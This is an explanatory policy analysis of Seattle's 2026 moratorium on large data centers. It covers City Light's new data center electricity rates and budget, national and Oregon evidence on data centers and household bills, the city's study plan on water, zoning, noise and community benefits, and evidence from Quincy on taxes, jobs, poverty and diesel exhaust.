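This principle is hard to apply consistently. City Light expects its annual sales to grow by 549 GWh between 2026 and 2032, mainly because of electric vehicles and heat pumps. One average-sized data center running at 80% of capacity would use almost as much, about 519 GWh a year. Households that buy electric cars also cause City Light to buy expensive new power, and families who just moved to Seattle did not help pay for the dams, yet both pay the same rates as their neighbors.

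There are better reasons to treat data centers differently. A single one adds as much demand as tens of thousands of homes, could be built in many other cities, and might leave before the utility has paid for the equipment that serves it. The city also wants people to switch from gasoline and gas heating to electricity, and charging them the full cost of new power would discourage that.

Sundberg noted in May that the industry could challenge the higher prices in court. City Light would have a stronger defense if it could show that the prices match the cost of service than if it had set them to keep data centers away.

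### Are existing data centers covered?

Sources differ on whether the new rate applies to all existing large data centers. South Seattle Emerald reported that it applies to "both new and existing large data centers". But Seattle City Light limits the policy to data centers requesting "new or expanded electric service", and in June it described the class as being for "large new or expanding data centers". The moratorium's findings, in Seattle City Council (2026), also refer to a rate for "new large load customers".

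City Light's description is more reliable because City Light runs the policy. An existing data center keeps its ordinary rate unless it expands and asks for enough additional service to come under the policy. South Seattle Emerald also reported that the rate would affect no more than five data centers in Tukwila. Those may be the ones already large enough to meet the threshold, in which case the policy would affect them only if they expanded.

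The threshold of "expanded electric service equaling 10 megavolt-amperes" (MVA) most naturally refers to the size of the request, so a site could add 9 MVA on ordinary terms. But it could also refer to the total after the expansion. A 6 MVA site would then come under the policy by adding just 4 MVA, and operators would find it much harder to avoid the higher rate by expanding in small steps.

It is also unclear whether an expanding site would pay the higher rate on all its power or only on the added power. City Light justifies the rate by the cost of additional supply, which supports charging it only on the added power.

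### Does the policy bind the two projects already filed?

The new electricity rates for large data centers would almost certainly apply to 301 Virginia Street and the SoDo project, though City Light does not appear to have said so. Both projects exceed the moratorium's 20 MVA limit, so they would need far more than 10 MVA of new service. Their early filings protect them from new land use laws but probably not from new electricity rates.

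The policy took effect immediately in July. A developer that had signed a service agreement before then might be able to argue for the old terms. But neither developer is likely to have signed one, since both were still settling basic details of their projects in June.

If both projects go ahead, they will be an early test of the policy. The moratorium can't stop either one, but City Light can make them wait for power and pay what it costs.

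### Where and how long it applies

Because the policy covers City Light's whole territory, a developer who moves a project from SoDo to Tukwila avoids the moratorium but still pays the higher rate. The policy also covers Seattle data centers of between 10 and 20 MVA, which the moratorium allows.

The policy will remain after the moratorium lapses in June 2027, but the ordinance sets City Light's rates only for 2027 and 2028. The council will have to set rates again for 2029 and could then raise or lower what data centers pay.

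### The 9.5% rate increases

The ordinance that created the data center class also raised City Light's average rate by 9.5% in 2027 and another 9.5% in 2028, a combined increase of 19.9%. The council approved it unanimously on 21 July, according to KIRO 7's *Council approves 9.5% Seattle City Light rate hikes* (2026). A typical household will pay about $10 a month more in 2027 and $20 a month more in 2028.

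After the first increase, 2027 rates will be only about 5% higher than what customers paid in early 2026, because bills then still included a 4% surcharge that 2027 bills will not.

City Light is raising the monthly charge that households pay regardless of use, so apartments with gas heat, which use little electricity, face increases of 16–17%. High Demand customers face a slightly smaller increase than average because of small changes in when they use power, according to minutes from Seattle City Light.

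Seattle City Light attributes the rate increases to inflation, aging equipment and growing demand. Prices for electrical parts and materials rose by nearly 39% between 2020 and 2025, and prices for wire and cable rose by 93%. City Light held rates down during the pandemic, so they fell behind these costs. It also has to replace old underground cables and overhaul generators at its dams.

The utility's budget shows how much each kind of cost contributes. Between 2026 and 2028, the revenue requirement grows by $250 million a year:

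| Cost | Increase by 2028 |
|---|---|
| Operations and maintenance | $78 million |
| Power and transmission, after wholesale sales | $76 million |
| Capital projects, debt payments and cash reserves | $64 million |
| Taxes and other items | $31 million |

Only $16 million of the increase is for new power sources. Sales grow by just 0.7% over the two years, so the utility has to spread much higher costs over nearly the same amount of electricity.

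### Did data centers cause them?

Charles Fitzgerald argued that data centers weren't to blame for Seattle's rising electricity prices in Platformonomics' *You Can't Blame Data Centers in Seattle for Our Skyrocketing Electricity Prices* (2026), an essay that GeekWire first published on 20 April. City Light had already raised rates by 5.4% for 2026 and expected further increases of 7–10% a year. Seattle's existing data centers were small, and Fitzgerald thought that large ones would never come because land and electricity cost too much. He compared a ban to "banning cattle grazing in midtown Manhattan", but thought a moratorium would at least stop Mayor Wilson from blaming technology companies for the utility's problems.

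He was right about the increases for 2027 and 2028. City Light forecast slightly lower sales to its Large and High Demand customers in 2027 than in 2026, and almost no growth through 2029. If it were raising rates to serve many new data centers, it would almost certainly have forecast more growth in those sales.

Fitzgerald was less convincing about demand. The two large projects filed before the ban show that high prices hadn't kept everyone away.

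Data centers may affect rates more after 2028, when City Light projects increases of 7–11% a year. In its financial forecast, the utility attributes demand growth mainly to electric vehicles and heat pumps. But Axios' *Seattle-area electricity rates are set to soar* reported that City Light expects demand to rise about 13% by 2035, mostly because of electric transportation and data centers. The two explanations may cover different years, since the financial forecast shows sales to large customers starting to grow in 2030.

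### Research on data centers and electricity bills

National studies have found that data centers can raise or lower electricity rates, mostly by small amounts. One found that residential electricity costs fell by 3.5% between 2015 and 2024 in areas that doubled their data center capacity, according to Odessa Record's *Data centers slow power rate hikes* (2026), an opinion article in an eastern Washington newspaper. A Georgia Tech working paper found a small average increase in rates in a subset of US counties after their first data center arrived. E3's *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), a consultancy's review, describes that paper and cautions that it can't settle how today's much larger clusters affect rates.

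The 3.5% result is weak evidence that data centers lower bills. Developers look for places with cheap electricity and spare capacity, so low prices may have attracted the data centers instead of resulting from them. It is better to look at what happened after a data center arrived, but a county's first data center may have been too small to affect the utility's costs.

E3 also found that large rate increases can occur where electricity use is falling. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reached similar results, except in the region served by PJM, which runs the grid across much of the eastern United States. PJM holds auctions that set how much power plants earn for being available when demand is high. E3 attributed part of the change in prices between the auctions for 2024/25 and 2025/26 to growing demand, mainly from data centers. Utilities throughout the region pay those prices, including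 ones with no new data centers.

Most of the national increase in electricity bills has causes other than data centers. Charles Hua, director of the consumer group PowerLines, told Fortune (2026) that data centers had become a scapegoat but might matter in some areas. Axios cited research co-authored by Ryan Hledik of the Brattle Group, a consultancy, that pointed to aging grids, wildfires, extreme weather, gas prices and state energy policies. In June, PolitiFact rated Senator Elizabeth Warren's claim about data centers and bills "Mostly False" because it gave the wrong impression of data centers' effect so far.

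The most useful evidence for Seattle comes from Oregon, which created separate rates for data centers under a state law called the POWER Act. In June 2026, Portland General Electric (PGE) asked to raise rates 29% for data centers and lower them for households and small businesses (Willamette Week, *PGE Seeks Increased Electricity Rates for Data Centers*, 2026). The new data center rate class covered 16 facilities owned by five companies (Quartz, 2026). The Oregon Citizens' Utility Board told Quartz that households had paid more than twice as much per kWh as data centers under the old rates.

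That gap alone doesn't prove a subsidy, because it costs less per kWh to deliver power to one large building than to thousands of homes. But state regulators investigated how PGE treated large customers before ordering the new rates, which shifted costs from households to data centers.

Households saved little under the new rates. The Oregon Public Utility Commission put the decrease for a typical home at about $1.91 a month, or 1.4%, which implies a monthly bill of about $136. At the May hearing in Seattle, a union speaker had claimed that Portland's bills rose by 50% in a few years, almost entirely because of data centers. An increase of that size would be about $45 a month, and the new rates reversed only 4% of it. The new rates may still undercharge data centers, but the speaker's claim looks greatly exaggerated.

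Seattle has less spare power than many places in the national studies had, so a large data center paying ordinary rates would be more likely to raise bills in Seattle. Oregon's experience suggests that a separate rate can shift much of the cost back to the companies responsible.

### Could pricing replace the moratorium?

The Seattle Times opinion essay suggested charging data centers the full cost of serving them as one alternative to a moratorium. City Light now has a policy meant to do this. The policy addresses electricity bills better than the moratorium does because it covers smaller data centers and those in neighboring cities, probably applies to projects that filed early, and continues after June 2027.

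The queue can also delay large data centers, even without the moratorium. If City Light has no power to spare until the 2030s, a developer with a building permit can't open one before then. This makes the strain on the grid a weaker reason to renew the moratorium than it was to adopt it.

But even a well-designed rate can't recover every cost. Seattle City Light reports that demand in the Northwest could grow by 30% over the next decade, with possible shortages during cold snaps by 2030. A data center that pays for its own new wind farm still competes with others for sites, equipment and space on transmission lines. That competition can raise the price of the other power City Light buys, and the utility would have trouble assigning the increase to one customer. PJM's auctions show the same effect on a much larger scale.

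A high price may not deter the richest companies, because developers now care as much about whether they can get power as about what it costs. That isn't a problem if the city only wants to protect other customers and the companies pay all their costs. But to save limited clean power for homes, transit and buildings that still burn gas, the city would have to limit data centers' electricity use as well as set a price.

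Many of the objections at the May hearings concerned problems other than electricity prices. Sundberg reported that Juarez listed water use, noise, air pollution, and the loss of commercial and industrial space. Rebecca Young, a resident, worried that developers would put data centers in South Seattle and Tukwila, which already have more than their share of industry and pollution. An electricity rate can reduce these problems only by making fewer projects worthwhile.

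The city could deal with most of these problems through zoning, noise limits and water charges, without a ban. But it didn't have those rules in June, and without a pause, more projects could have vested before it wrote them.

Pricing therefore removes much of the original case for the moratorium, but doesn't by itself make it unnecessary. The main reason for the pause now is to give the city time to decide where large data centers can go and what effects on neighbors to allow.

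## The one-year study: questions, departments and deadlines

The City of Seattle attached a two-page work plan to the moratorium. The plan gives four departments until early 2027 to propose permanent rules for large data centers, so that the council can vote on zoning by March, before the moratorium lapses on 11 June. By early December 2026, the new electricity terms were in force, but the water study, due five weeks earlier, had not appeared.

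| Department | Question | Due | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| City Light | How can the utility keep the cost of serving data centers off other customers' electricity bills? | 1 July 2026 | New rates and terms in force since July |
| Seattle Public Utilities (SPU) | How can the city do the same for water bills, and could data centers use non-potable water for cooling? | 30 October 2026 | No published report |
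| Seattle Department of Construction and Inspections (SDCI) | Where should data centers go, and what building standards should they meet? | January 2027, for council action by March | Not yet due |
| Office of Sustainability and Environment (OSE) | What should data centers do for the surrounding area, voluntarily or as a condition of a permit? | 1 February 2027 | Not yet due |
| No single department | How would data centers affect the economy, and where would they go if Seattle refused them? | No date | No published report |

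City Light had its proposal before a council committee by 17 June, two weeks early, because it had started drafting the policy before the moratorium. The work plan also called for the utility's analysis, which City Light may have given to the council but does not appear to have published.

SPU may likewise have sent its water report to the council without publishing it. If the report is late, it could delay the zoning proposal too, because SDCI can't write building standards until it knows which cooling systems the city wants.

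### What Resolution 32204 adds

The council passed Resolution 32204 on the same day as the moratorium. In the resolution, which sets out policy but isn't a law, the council asks the mayor's departments to cooperate. Its title, as it appears in tldrgov's copy of the 3 June committee agenda, lists six kinds of long-term impact: the electrical grid, water use, customers' utility costs, land use, the local economy and jobs, and public health. The council's April description of the draft also listed environmental sustainability and community well-being. It is unclear whether those two remain in the final text.

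The main additions are jobs and public health. The work plan doesn't assign a health study to anyone, although it directs OSE to consider limits on noise, heat, and air and water pollution. Without health evidence, it would be hard to decide how strict those limits should be.

The resolution may also cover smaller data centers. The April draft defined data centers by their equipment, such as servers and backup generators, and the council mentioned no minimum size. Kettle's amendment also suggests a broader scope, because it calls for an analysis of how much hospitals, schools and government depend on the city's existing sites. The council has announced no deadlines for any of these analyses.

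### Where would the data centers go instead?

On 1 May the Seattle Mayor's Office promised a report on the economic impacts of data centers, but did not name an author or a date. The report is to consider where companies would most likely build if Seattle permanently prohibited or restricted data centers. In the work plan, the council only told departments to coordinate their economic analysis.

How much a ban would achieve depends partly on where the data centers would go instead. A data center that moved from SoDo to Tukwila would still depend on City Light and add to the same power shortage. One that moved to a state with more coal and gas plants could cause more pollution overall, though less of it in Seattle. The difference in overall pollution may be smaller than it looks, because City Light can't sell hydropower to other utilities if a local data center is using it, and some of those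 utilities would burn gas instead.

The report will also cover how data centers fit into the city's emergency planning. The mayor's office didn't explain what this means, but at a minimum the city needs to know which data centers have to keep running because emergency call centers rely on them. City Light would also have to decide which ones to cut off before homes if power ran short during a cold snap.

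### Water for cooling

Data centers use water mainly to carry away heat, and the amount depends on the cooling system. Evaporative cooling, which is common in newer and larger data centers, consumes a lot of water because some of it evaporates. According to Water Foundation's *Water & Data Centers* (2026), American data centers directly consume 17–19 billion gallons a year and could consume 60–110 billion by 2030. One speaker at the May hearing cited 720 billion gallons a year, which is more than six times the top of the 2030 range.

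For a water utility, the day of highest demand can matter more than the yearly total. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (2026), a paper on data centers and public water systems, describes a request for 6 million gallons a day for a proposed data center in Newton County, Georgia. Supplying that much could have used up the county's entire surplus.

A data center that needed a million gallons a day on 30 hot days and none for the rest of the year would use 30 million gallons a year, the same as a factory that used 82,000 gallons every day. If SPU charged both only by the gallon, they would pay the same, but the data center would need pipes and pumps with 12 times the capacity. SPU could solve this by also charging for the capacity it reserves for each customer. The Water Foundation recommends that developers pay for the upgrades their projects require.

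Under the work plan, SPU is to consider non-potable water, which isn't clean enough to drink, such as treated wastewater. Data centers mostly use drinking water now, so switching would leave more for everyone else, but it requires separate pipes. SPU would also need help from King County, which treats Seattle's wastewater but isn't on the work plan's list of groups to consult.

A developer can avoid most water use with dry cooling, which uses fans and sealed pipes to move heat into the air but needs more electricity. This is probably a good trade in Seattle, because the mild climate limits the extra electricity and most of it would be used on hot days, while City Light's demand peaks in winter. The city could require dry cooling through its building standards if the water study supports it.

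### Spacing between sites and rules by size

SDCI has to consider spacing, meaning a minimum distance between data centers. Noise is one reason to have it, because sound from several sites adds up. For equally loud sites, the formula is:

total in decibels = level from one site + 10 × log₁₀(number of sites)

If four data centers each produced 50 decibels at the same house, the total would be 56 decibels, even though each one met a 50-decibel limit. Spacing them apart would prevent this and would also keep several large customers from depending on the same substation or water main.

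But spacing doesn't reduce the total power or water that data centers use. It would also work poorly downtown, where data centers benefit from being close to the Westin Building.

SDCI could exempt the smaller downtown sites. Under the work plan, it is to distinguish large data centers from "small, medium, or co-located/mixed use" ones, including those already operating in Seattle and nearby. But if SDCI exempted all colocation sites, a 60 MVA project with many tenants could avoid the rules for large data centers, so capacity is a safer test than colocation.

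SDCI has little to start from. Seattle's code defines a data center as a facility above 20 MVA, so rules for a 15 MVA site would need a new definition. SDCI would also need a list of existing sites, which council staff didn't have in May. City Light's billing records could supply most of that list.

### Noise, generators, disclosure and labor

The work plan puts noise and generators in OSE's benefits framework rather than in SDCI's zoning proposal. OSE has to consider maximum noise levels, monitoring and ways to reduce noise. Cooling fans can run all night, while backup generators run mainly during tests and power failures. A limit on average noise over a day would do little to restrict a loud one-hour generator test, so the city may need separate limits for fans and generators.

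OSE must also consider limiting fossil fuels for backup power. Most data centers use diesel generators, whose exhaust harms people nearby. Batteries can replace the generators during short outages, but not easily during long ones. A 19 MW data center would need 456 MWh to run for 24 hours, or roughly 100 batteries the size of shipping containers. Renewable diesel isn't a fossil fuel, but it still produces exhaust. Cleaner engines and limits on testing hours would be easier to require.

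OSE could also bar operators from running diesel generators to make the cuts in peak demand that City Light's new terms require.

The disclosure item calls for independently verified data on emissions, water and energy. The city will have to decide how often companies report and in how much detail. Yearly totals would not show how much water a site uses on the hottest days, so the Water Foundation wants companies to report peak demand as well. It also recommends publishing developers' projected use so that residents can compare it with actual use.

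On labor, the work plan includes "onsite workforce requirements" but doesn't define them. They could be standards for pay and training, or a minimum number of permanent employees. A minimum would address Neil Patel's complaint that data centers replace workplaces with nearly empty buildings, but it might force companies to hire people they don't need. Pay and safety standards for construction workers would probably help more people, because far more people build a data center than work in it afterward.

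The Washington State Labor Council's *2026.29 Resolution* (2026) supports a surcharge tied to weatherizing homes in the community. It also calls for operators that receive tax incentives or faster permits to disclose their progress on the labor council's goals.

### Voluntary agreements and permit conditions

The work plan lets OSE make each part of the community benefits framework either a voluntary commitment or, where the law allows, a permit requirement. A developer usually makes a voluntary commitment through a community benefits agreement, a contract that might promise money for housing or a limit on water use. In return, the developer may want the city to support the project or local groups to stop opposing it. If the developer breaks its promise, the other side may have to sue.

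A permit condition is mandatory. The city can refuse the permit if the developer won't accept the condition, and can fine the owner or order work to stop if the owner later violates it. But under US Supreme Court rulings, a condition that makes a developer give up money or land must relate to the project's effects and be roughly proportional to them. Seattle could easily justify requiring quieter fans, while it would have more trouble making a data center with 30 employees pay for a daycare, which is one of the benefits the work plan suggests. The plan also suggests affordable housing, transportation, trees and district energy, which means piping waste heat to nearby buildings.

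350 Seattle distrusts voluntary agreements. Ben Jones told Sundberg that promising them "in lieu of the normal structures of enforcement" is a tactic the industry uses nationwide, and that the companies often get large tax breaks too. Jones wants data centers to contribute enough to leave the surrounding community better off overall.

The criticism is persuasive when an agreement replaces rules the city could have imposed, but weaker when it adds something the city has no power to require. Seattle could put noise, pollution and water limits in its permits and negotiate only for extras such as housing.

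*Powering Progress*, from the research organization World Resources Institute (WRI), describes what WRI believes is the first public community benefits agreement for a data center project. Three developers in Lancaster, Pennsylvania, agreed to provide $20 million for sustainability and the local economy, use only clean energy, and comply with water caps and noise restrictions. The city has to enforce the agreement, so a less interested future administration could let violations pass. WRI also describes community benefits ordinances like Detroit's, which set a framework for agreements so that residents don't have to organize from scratch for every project.

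An agreement also depends on bargaining power. A developer has a reason to offer benefits if it needs a zoning change or political support, but not if it already has the right to build. The developers of the two projects filed before the ban probably have that right. Seattle could still set conditions through the projects' environmental reviews, but it couldn't make either developer fund a daycare under a framework written in 2027.

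### Who the city must consult

Departments preparing the benefits framework should consult labor unions, building trades, energy policy and environmental organizations, consumer advocates, neighborhood groups, tribes, affected companies and the Puget Sound Clean Air Agency, which regulates air pollution in Seattle and the surrounding counties. The work plan calls for this consultation only for the framework, not for the water study or the zoning proposal, although the council will have to hold a hearing on new zoning rules.

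The unions may disagree with one another. UNITE HERE Local 8 supported the moratorium because of electricity costs, while construction unions stand to gain work from new data centers. MLK Labor, King County's labor council, asks the city in its *Resolution on Data Centers and AI* to convene a stakeholder process, with the unions involved in these projects as "central participants". It argues that these unions have practical solutions to concerns about energy, water and noise.

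The list doesn't include neighboring cities, though Lin said in April that Seattle should work with them. Tukwila is the most likely place for a developer to go if Seattle's rules are too strict. Jones complained that the council hadn't explained clearly enough how it would use feedback.

### Questions the work plan leaves out

The study's most important omission is a limit on total data center capacity. The departments have to work out how to reduce the impacts of data centers, but not how much capacity Seattle needs or can support. At the July hearing, one speaker told the council that residents should help decide that amount, according to KIRO 7. Without a limit, the city could approve ten projects that each meet every standard but together use too much power.

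The work plan also doesn't address what happens if a data center closes. A building full of cooling equipment may be hard to reuse, and SoDo has little industrial land to spare. The city could require a developer to set aside money for removing the equipment, as governments often require for mines and landfills.

The disclosure item covers emissions, water use and energy use, but not the nondisclosure agreements that City Light signed with developers. State legislators may ban such agreements, but the city could stop signing them without waiting for a state law. The framework also doesn't mention light pollution, which Juarez and some residents listed among their concerns.

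Some critics mainly object to AI itself, especially its effects on jobs. The resolution's list includes jobs, but no department has to study whether Seattle workers will lose their jobs to AI. MLK Labor acknowledged that the city can't easily deal with all of these concerns. Blocking a data center in SoDo wouldn't stop a Seattle employer from using AI that runs elsewhere.

### What happens if the deadlines slip

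Missing a deadline in the work plan carries no penalty and doesn't end the moratorium. Without another emergency declaration, Wilson would have to sign permanent rules by about 11 May for them to be in force when the moratorium lapses. If the council planned to vote at the end of March, it would have about six weeks to spare.

The order of the deadlines could cause trouble because SDCI's zoning proposal is due in January and OSE has until 1 February to finish the framework. If the city wants noise and generator limits in its permits, someone will have to add them to SDCI's legislation before the March vote.

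SDCI also has to align its proposal with state law, which may soon change. On 30 November, Governor Bob Ferguson and two legislators announced that they would seek statewide rules on electricity costs, water and disclosure, Sundberg reported. The legislature's 2027 session runs from 11 January to 25 April, so Seattle's council may have to vote before it knows what the state will require. The council could avoid some of the risk of conflicting with state rules by leaving those subjects out of the first ordinance and adding them later.

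An environmental appeal could take longer than any of this. If someone appealed at the end of January 2027 and the case took 285 days, the average for appeals the city won after a full hearing, it would end in mid-November. One six-month renewal of the moratorium, to December 2027, would be just long enough. A bill the council was considering in May would limit such appeals and remove most of this risk.

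If the moratorium lapsed before new rules took effect, even for a few days, a complete application filed in that gap could vest under the old zoning code. City Light's higher rates and its queue for service would still apply.

### The choices for June 2027

KIRO 7 named three options: renewing the moratorium, adopting permanent regulations, or prohibiting new AI data centers. The council could also let the moratorium lapse and rely on electricity prices.

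The work plan is designed to lead to permanent regulations, with standards that "avoid, minimize, or mitigate" the effects of data centers. No department has to draft a ban. This fits Lin's original aim of prohibiting very large data centers unless they could be built sustainably. The city could do this by requiring a conditional use permit, which it would grant only if a project met criteria such as dry cooling and a maximum noise level.

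The council could pass a permanent ban, but it would need to write it separately, and the mayor's economic report would be important evidence. A ban on only AI data centers would be hard to enforce because a colocation site's tenants can start running AI at any time. The city would do better to ban data centers above a certain capacity, as the moratorium does.

Renewal is the easiest choice if the studies are late. It requires another hearing and new findings, but only five of the nine councilmembers' votes if the council acts early enough for an ordinary law to take effect by 11 June. If the council waits until the last month, it will need to declare another emergency, which takes seven votes.

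Debora Juarez, who cast one of those nine votes, is no longer on the council. She had been appointed only until November 2026, according to Seattle City Council's *Council appoints Debora Juarez to fill District 5 vacancy*. She declined to run in the 3 November special election, according to Wikipedia's *2026 Seattle City Council 5th district special election*, and the winner serves through 2027. One new member is unlikely to reverse a 9–0 vote, but the council has lost its harshest critic of data centers, who sponsored the resolution and chaired the committee that oversees City Light.

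If the council renews the moratorium for six months, its members may have to vote on permanent rules during their campaigns, because all seven district seats are on the ballot in November 2027.

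## What existing data centers have done in Quincy, Tukwila and downtown Seattle

Quincy, a farm town of about 8,500 people in central Washington, has had large data centers since 2007. Their taxes helped pay for much of what the town has built since then, but Seattle is so much bigger that it can't expect a similar windfall. The smaller data centers in Tukwila and downtown Seattle are a better guide to what Seattle might get, though far fewer people have studied them.

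### Quincy's tax windfall

The fullest official figures are in the Washington State Department of Revenue's *Data Center Workgroup* (2025), the preliminary report of a group that Governor Ferguson set up. In 2006, the ten largest taxpayers in Grant County, which includes Quincy, owned property worth $313 million and paid $4.2 million in tax. In 2025, the ten largest owned property worth $6.1 billion and paid $54.3 million. Seven of those ten were data centers, six of them in Quincy.

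The tax those ten paid rose by 1,178%. The department gave the figure as 1,277%, which is the 2025 amount as a percentage of the 2006 amount, and GeekWire repeated the error. The opinion essay in The Seattle Times rounded the incorrect figure to "nearly 1,300%".

The $54.3 million includes money from three taxpayers that aren't data centers, and Quincy shares the total with other governments, such as the county and the school district. Quincy's own property tax revenue rose from $839,300 in 1998 to $4.29 million 20 years later, according to The Daily Herald's *Data centers*.

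Delaware Public Media (2025) reported that data centers pay about 75% of Quincy's property taxes. Better Cities Project, a group that works on city policy, puts the share at 57%, citing CNN. The 57% may instead be the share for the school district, where data centers pay 57 cents of each property tax dollar, according to Tulsa Flyer.

Quincy's city tax rate fell from $3.12 per $1,000 of property value in 2006 to $0.88 in 2025. Data USA's *Quincy, WA* puts the town's median home value in 2024 at $336,800. The owner of a home worth that much would pay the city about $296 a year, compared with $1,051 at the old rate. The Seattle Times essay called this a 70% fall in residents' property tax rates, but that figure applies only to the city's portion. The most common total property tax bill is still between $2,000 and $3,000. Some of the fall would have happened anyway, because state law limits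 how fast a city's property tax revenue can grow, so rates drop when home values rise.

Quincy has used its larger tax base to build a city hall, a fire station, a wastewater treatment plant and a water reuse system. About 80% of its streets now have sidewalks, up from about 5%. Voters also approved a $108 million school bond, and property taxes on data centers cover most of it, Michigan Public (2025) reported. Most of the 850 students at the high school it paid for qualify for free or reduced-price lunch.

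Quincy's hospital shows how much tax money can matter in a small town. In 2017 it lost 9.9% on its operations but had a 5.1% surplus after taxes were included, according to Quincy Valley Medical Center (2026). By 2022 it was making 10% on operations and 27.2% with taxes. All local property owners pay those taxes, so data centers contributed only part of the money.

This windfall depends on the size of the community that shares it. In 1998 all the property in Quincy was worth $217 million. Carlyle's proposed SoDo project had a nominal value of $220 million even before it doubled in size, so it alone would have doubled Quincy's 1998 tax base, but in Seattle it would hardly change anyone's tax rate.

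### Did poverty fall?

The Seattle Times essay also said that Quincy's poverty rate had roughly halved over the past decade. Microsoft, which has two campuses there, reports a fall from 29.4% in 2012 to 13.1% in 2023. CensusDepth's *Quincy city, Washington*, which republishes federal survey data, gives the same figure for 2023. Better Cities Project and Data USA both give 6.2% for 2024, which would mean the rate halved again in one year.

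That second fall is almost certainly a statistical accident. The U.S. Census Bureau estimates poverty in cities by pooling five years of surveys, so the 2023 estimate (2019 to 2023) and the 2024 estimate (2020 to 2024) share four years. For the pooled rate to drop by 6.9 points, the rate in 2024 alone would have to be about 35 points lower than in 2019. The survey much more likely reached too few people in a town of 8,000 to give a precise estimate.

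The earlier decline in the poverty rate is large enough that some of it is probably real. But the 2012 estimate covers 2008 to 2012, which includes a severe recession. A fair test would compare Quincy with similar farm towns that have no data centers. Better schools and lower taxes may also have attracted people with higher incomes, which would lower the poverty rate without raising any poor family's income.

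### How many people data centers employ

Data centers have directly created about 900 jobs in Quincy, according to the Department of Revenue, or about 30 for each of the town's roughly 30 data centers. OPB's *A small town in Central Washington is Microsoft’s answer to the data center backlash* (2026) reports that each data center can run with 50 or fewer employees, but that together they are a substantial employer. Microsoft employs about 400 people at its data centers across central Washington and expects to have nearly 700 employees and contractors by the end of 2026.

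For residents, farming is still the largest industry, with 970 of the town's 3,850 workers. Education and manufacturing come next.

A colocation data center in Puyallup, a city near Tacoma, is closer to what developers have proposed in Seattle. Its operator, Centeris, told the state workgroup that it has 21 full-time employees, plus 45 union workers who keep the building running. Each tenant has another 5 to 10 people. During a 21-month renovation, electricians and other tradespeople worked about 396,000 hours, equal to 190 people working full-time for a year. These figures come from the company, but they fit the usual pattern of many jobs during construction and few afterward.

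*Turning the data center boom into long-term local prosperity*, from the Washington, DC think tank Brookings, describes the same pattern nationally. The claim that data centers create few lasting jobs is therefore right about individual buildings. Industry estimates are larger because they include jobs at suppliers and in shops where workers spend their wages. Presentations to the state workgroup put these at four to six for every direct job, but these figures come from economic models. Researchers have to compare places that got a data center with similar places that didn't to measure the actual effect.

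### The Brookings study

The Seattle Times essay relied on a study of this kind by the economists Dany Bahar and Greg Wright, which Brookings published in 2026. The essay quoted their finding that private employment rose 4–5% over five to six years in counties that received a first large data center. Brookings has since replaced that result with a much smaller one.

The May draft of the full paper, *Data Centers and Local Labor Markets* (Bahar and Wright, 2026), covers 93 counties whose first data center above 100,000 square feet opened between 2008 and 2024. Between 2003 and 2007, those counties grew by 13.6%, compared with 7.8% for other counties. A simple regression gave a 15% gain in employment, but part of that growth would have happened anyway.

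To remove it, they built an artificial twin for each county, a weighted average of counties that never got a large data center. They chose the weights so that the twin's past employment followed the real county's as closely as possible. The estimated effect is the difference in employment between the county and its twin after the data center opened. Six years later, the average effect was 4.2%, equivalent to a county having 104,200 jobs when its twin had 100,000.

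For the median county, the estimate implied about 4,400 extra jobs. That is hard to believe, because the draft also says a hyperscale campus typically employs 50 to 200 people. Even if a campus employed 200, each of those jobs would have had to create about 21 others. The draft cites earlier research that found each new job in industries that sell outside the area creates about 1.6 local service jobs, or 2.5 if the new job is in high tech.

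Counties with one large data center gained 5.8% in total employment, while counties with several gained only 2.5%. This is also odd, because if data centers were causing the growth, more of them should usually have led to more growth. The essay's claim that clusters "generate the largest effects" was true in the draft only of the information sector, which includes software, media and telecommunications.

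*New evidence on data center employment effects*, Bahar and Wright's revised brief, compares places that got a data center with places where a company announced one and then canceled it. This is a better comparison because companies chose both groups for their land, power and internet connections.

| | May 2026 draft | Revised brief |
|---|---|---|
| Data centers in the sample | About 770 | About 1,500, plus 52 canceled projects |
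| Private employment | Up 4–5% | No figure |
| Information jobs | Up 22% across the whole sector | Data processing up 56%, telecommunications up 43% |
| Wages | Up about 3% | No change |
| Home prices | Up 2%, not statistically significant | Up 2–5% |
| Extra jobs in a typical county | About 4,400, including 500 in information | About 100–200 |

The revised total seems to count only jobs in data processing and telecommunications, so the fair comparison is with the draft's 500 information jobs. The new design is also limited because it relies on only 52 canceled projects. Companies may have canceled some of them because the local economy or power supply was getting worse, which would make the effects of data centers elsewhere look better than they were.

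Other studies disagree about whether data centers increase employment. Webull reports that Daniel Yue and Yiyang Zeng of Georgia Tech found employment 0.9% higher during the first three years after a data center opened. The gain later reached about 3.5%, according to Fortune (2026). *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, also reports gains in total and construction employment. Its estimates rely on places where terrain made long fiber-optic cables cheap to lay, which should influence where data centers go without otherwise affecting jobs. But Bahar and Wright cite an earlier study of Texas by the economist Michael Hicks that found no measurable effect on total employment.

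### Would Seattle see the same gains?

Even the 4–5% estimate would be a poor forecast for Seattle. Among the draft's counties with only colocation data centers, the median had 366,000 private-sector jobs. A 4.2% gain there would be about 15,000 jobs, far more than a building with a few dozen staff could plausibly support. The draft also excluded places that had large data centers before 2008, such as Northern Virginia and the Chicago area. It may have excluded King County, since DataBank's site in Tukwila opened in 2000.

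Job growth differed by type of data center. In the draft, information employment rose by 43% in counties with only hyperscale data centers and didn't rise in counties with only colocation centers. The revised brief reports that telecommunications jobs grew only around hyperscale sites. This is probably because a hyperscale company hires local contractors for its network, while a colocation company rents space to customers who may work anywhere. Digital Realty's downtown building would be a colocation center, and Equinix and Sabey are also mainly colocation companies.

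Yue and Zeng found larger gains in metropolitan areas, which is more favorable to Seattle. But a metropolitan county can have cheap open land at its edges, where a data center displaces little. In SoDo, a data center takes up industrial land that another employer could use. If a data center with 30 workers were built where a warehouse with 60 would otherwise have gone, the site would have 30 fewer jobs.

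Lasting employment depends more on a data center's type and location than on its size. Zoning can protect land for businesses that employ more people.

### Diesel generators in Quincy

The evidence from Quincy is much better on air pollution than on jobs, because in 2012 a state board ordered Microsoft and other companies to study the health risks of diesel exhaust. The companies submitted their assessment in 2018, but it had technical errors, so the state redid the analysis and published the results in the Washington Department of Ecology's *Health Risks from Diesel Emissions in the Quincy Area* (2020).

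Ecology counted more than 300 backup generators with permits at eight data centers, though its list adds up to 285 after later revisions. Most can produce 2 to 3 MW each. They ran so rarely that in 2016 the data centers emitted about 12% of the diesel particles their permits allowed. Trucks, trains, and farm and construction equipment produced more than three-quarters of total diesel particle emissions.

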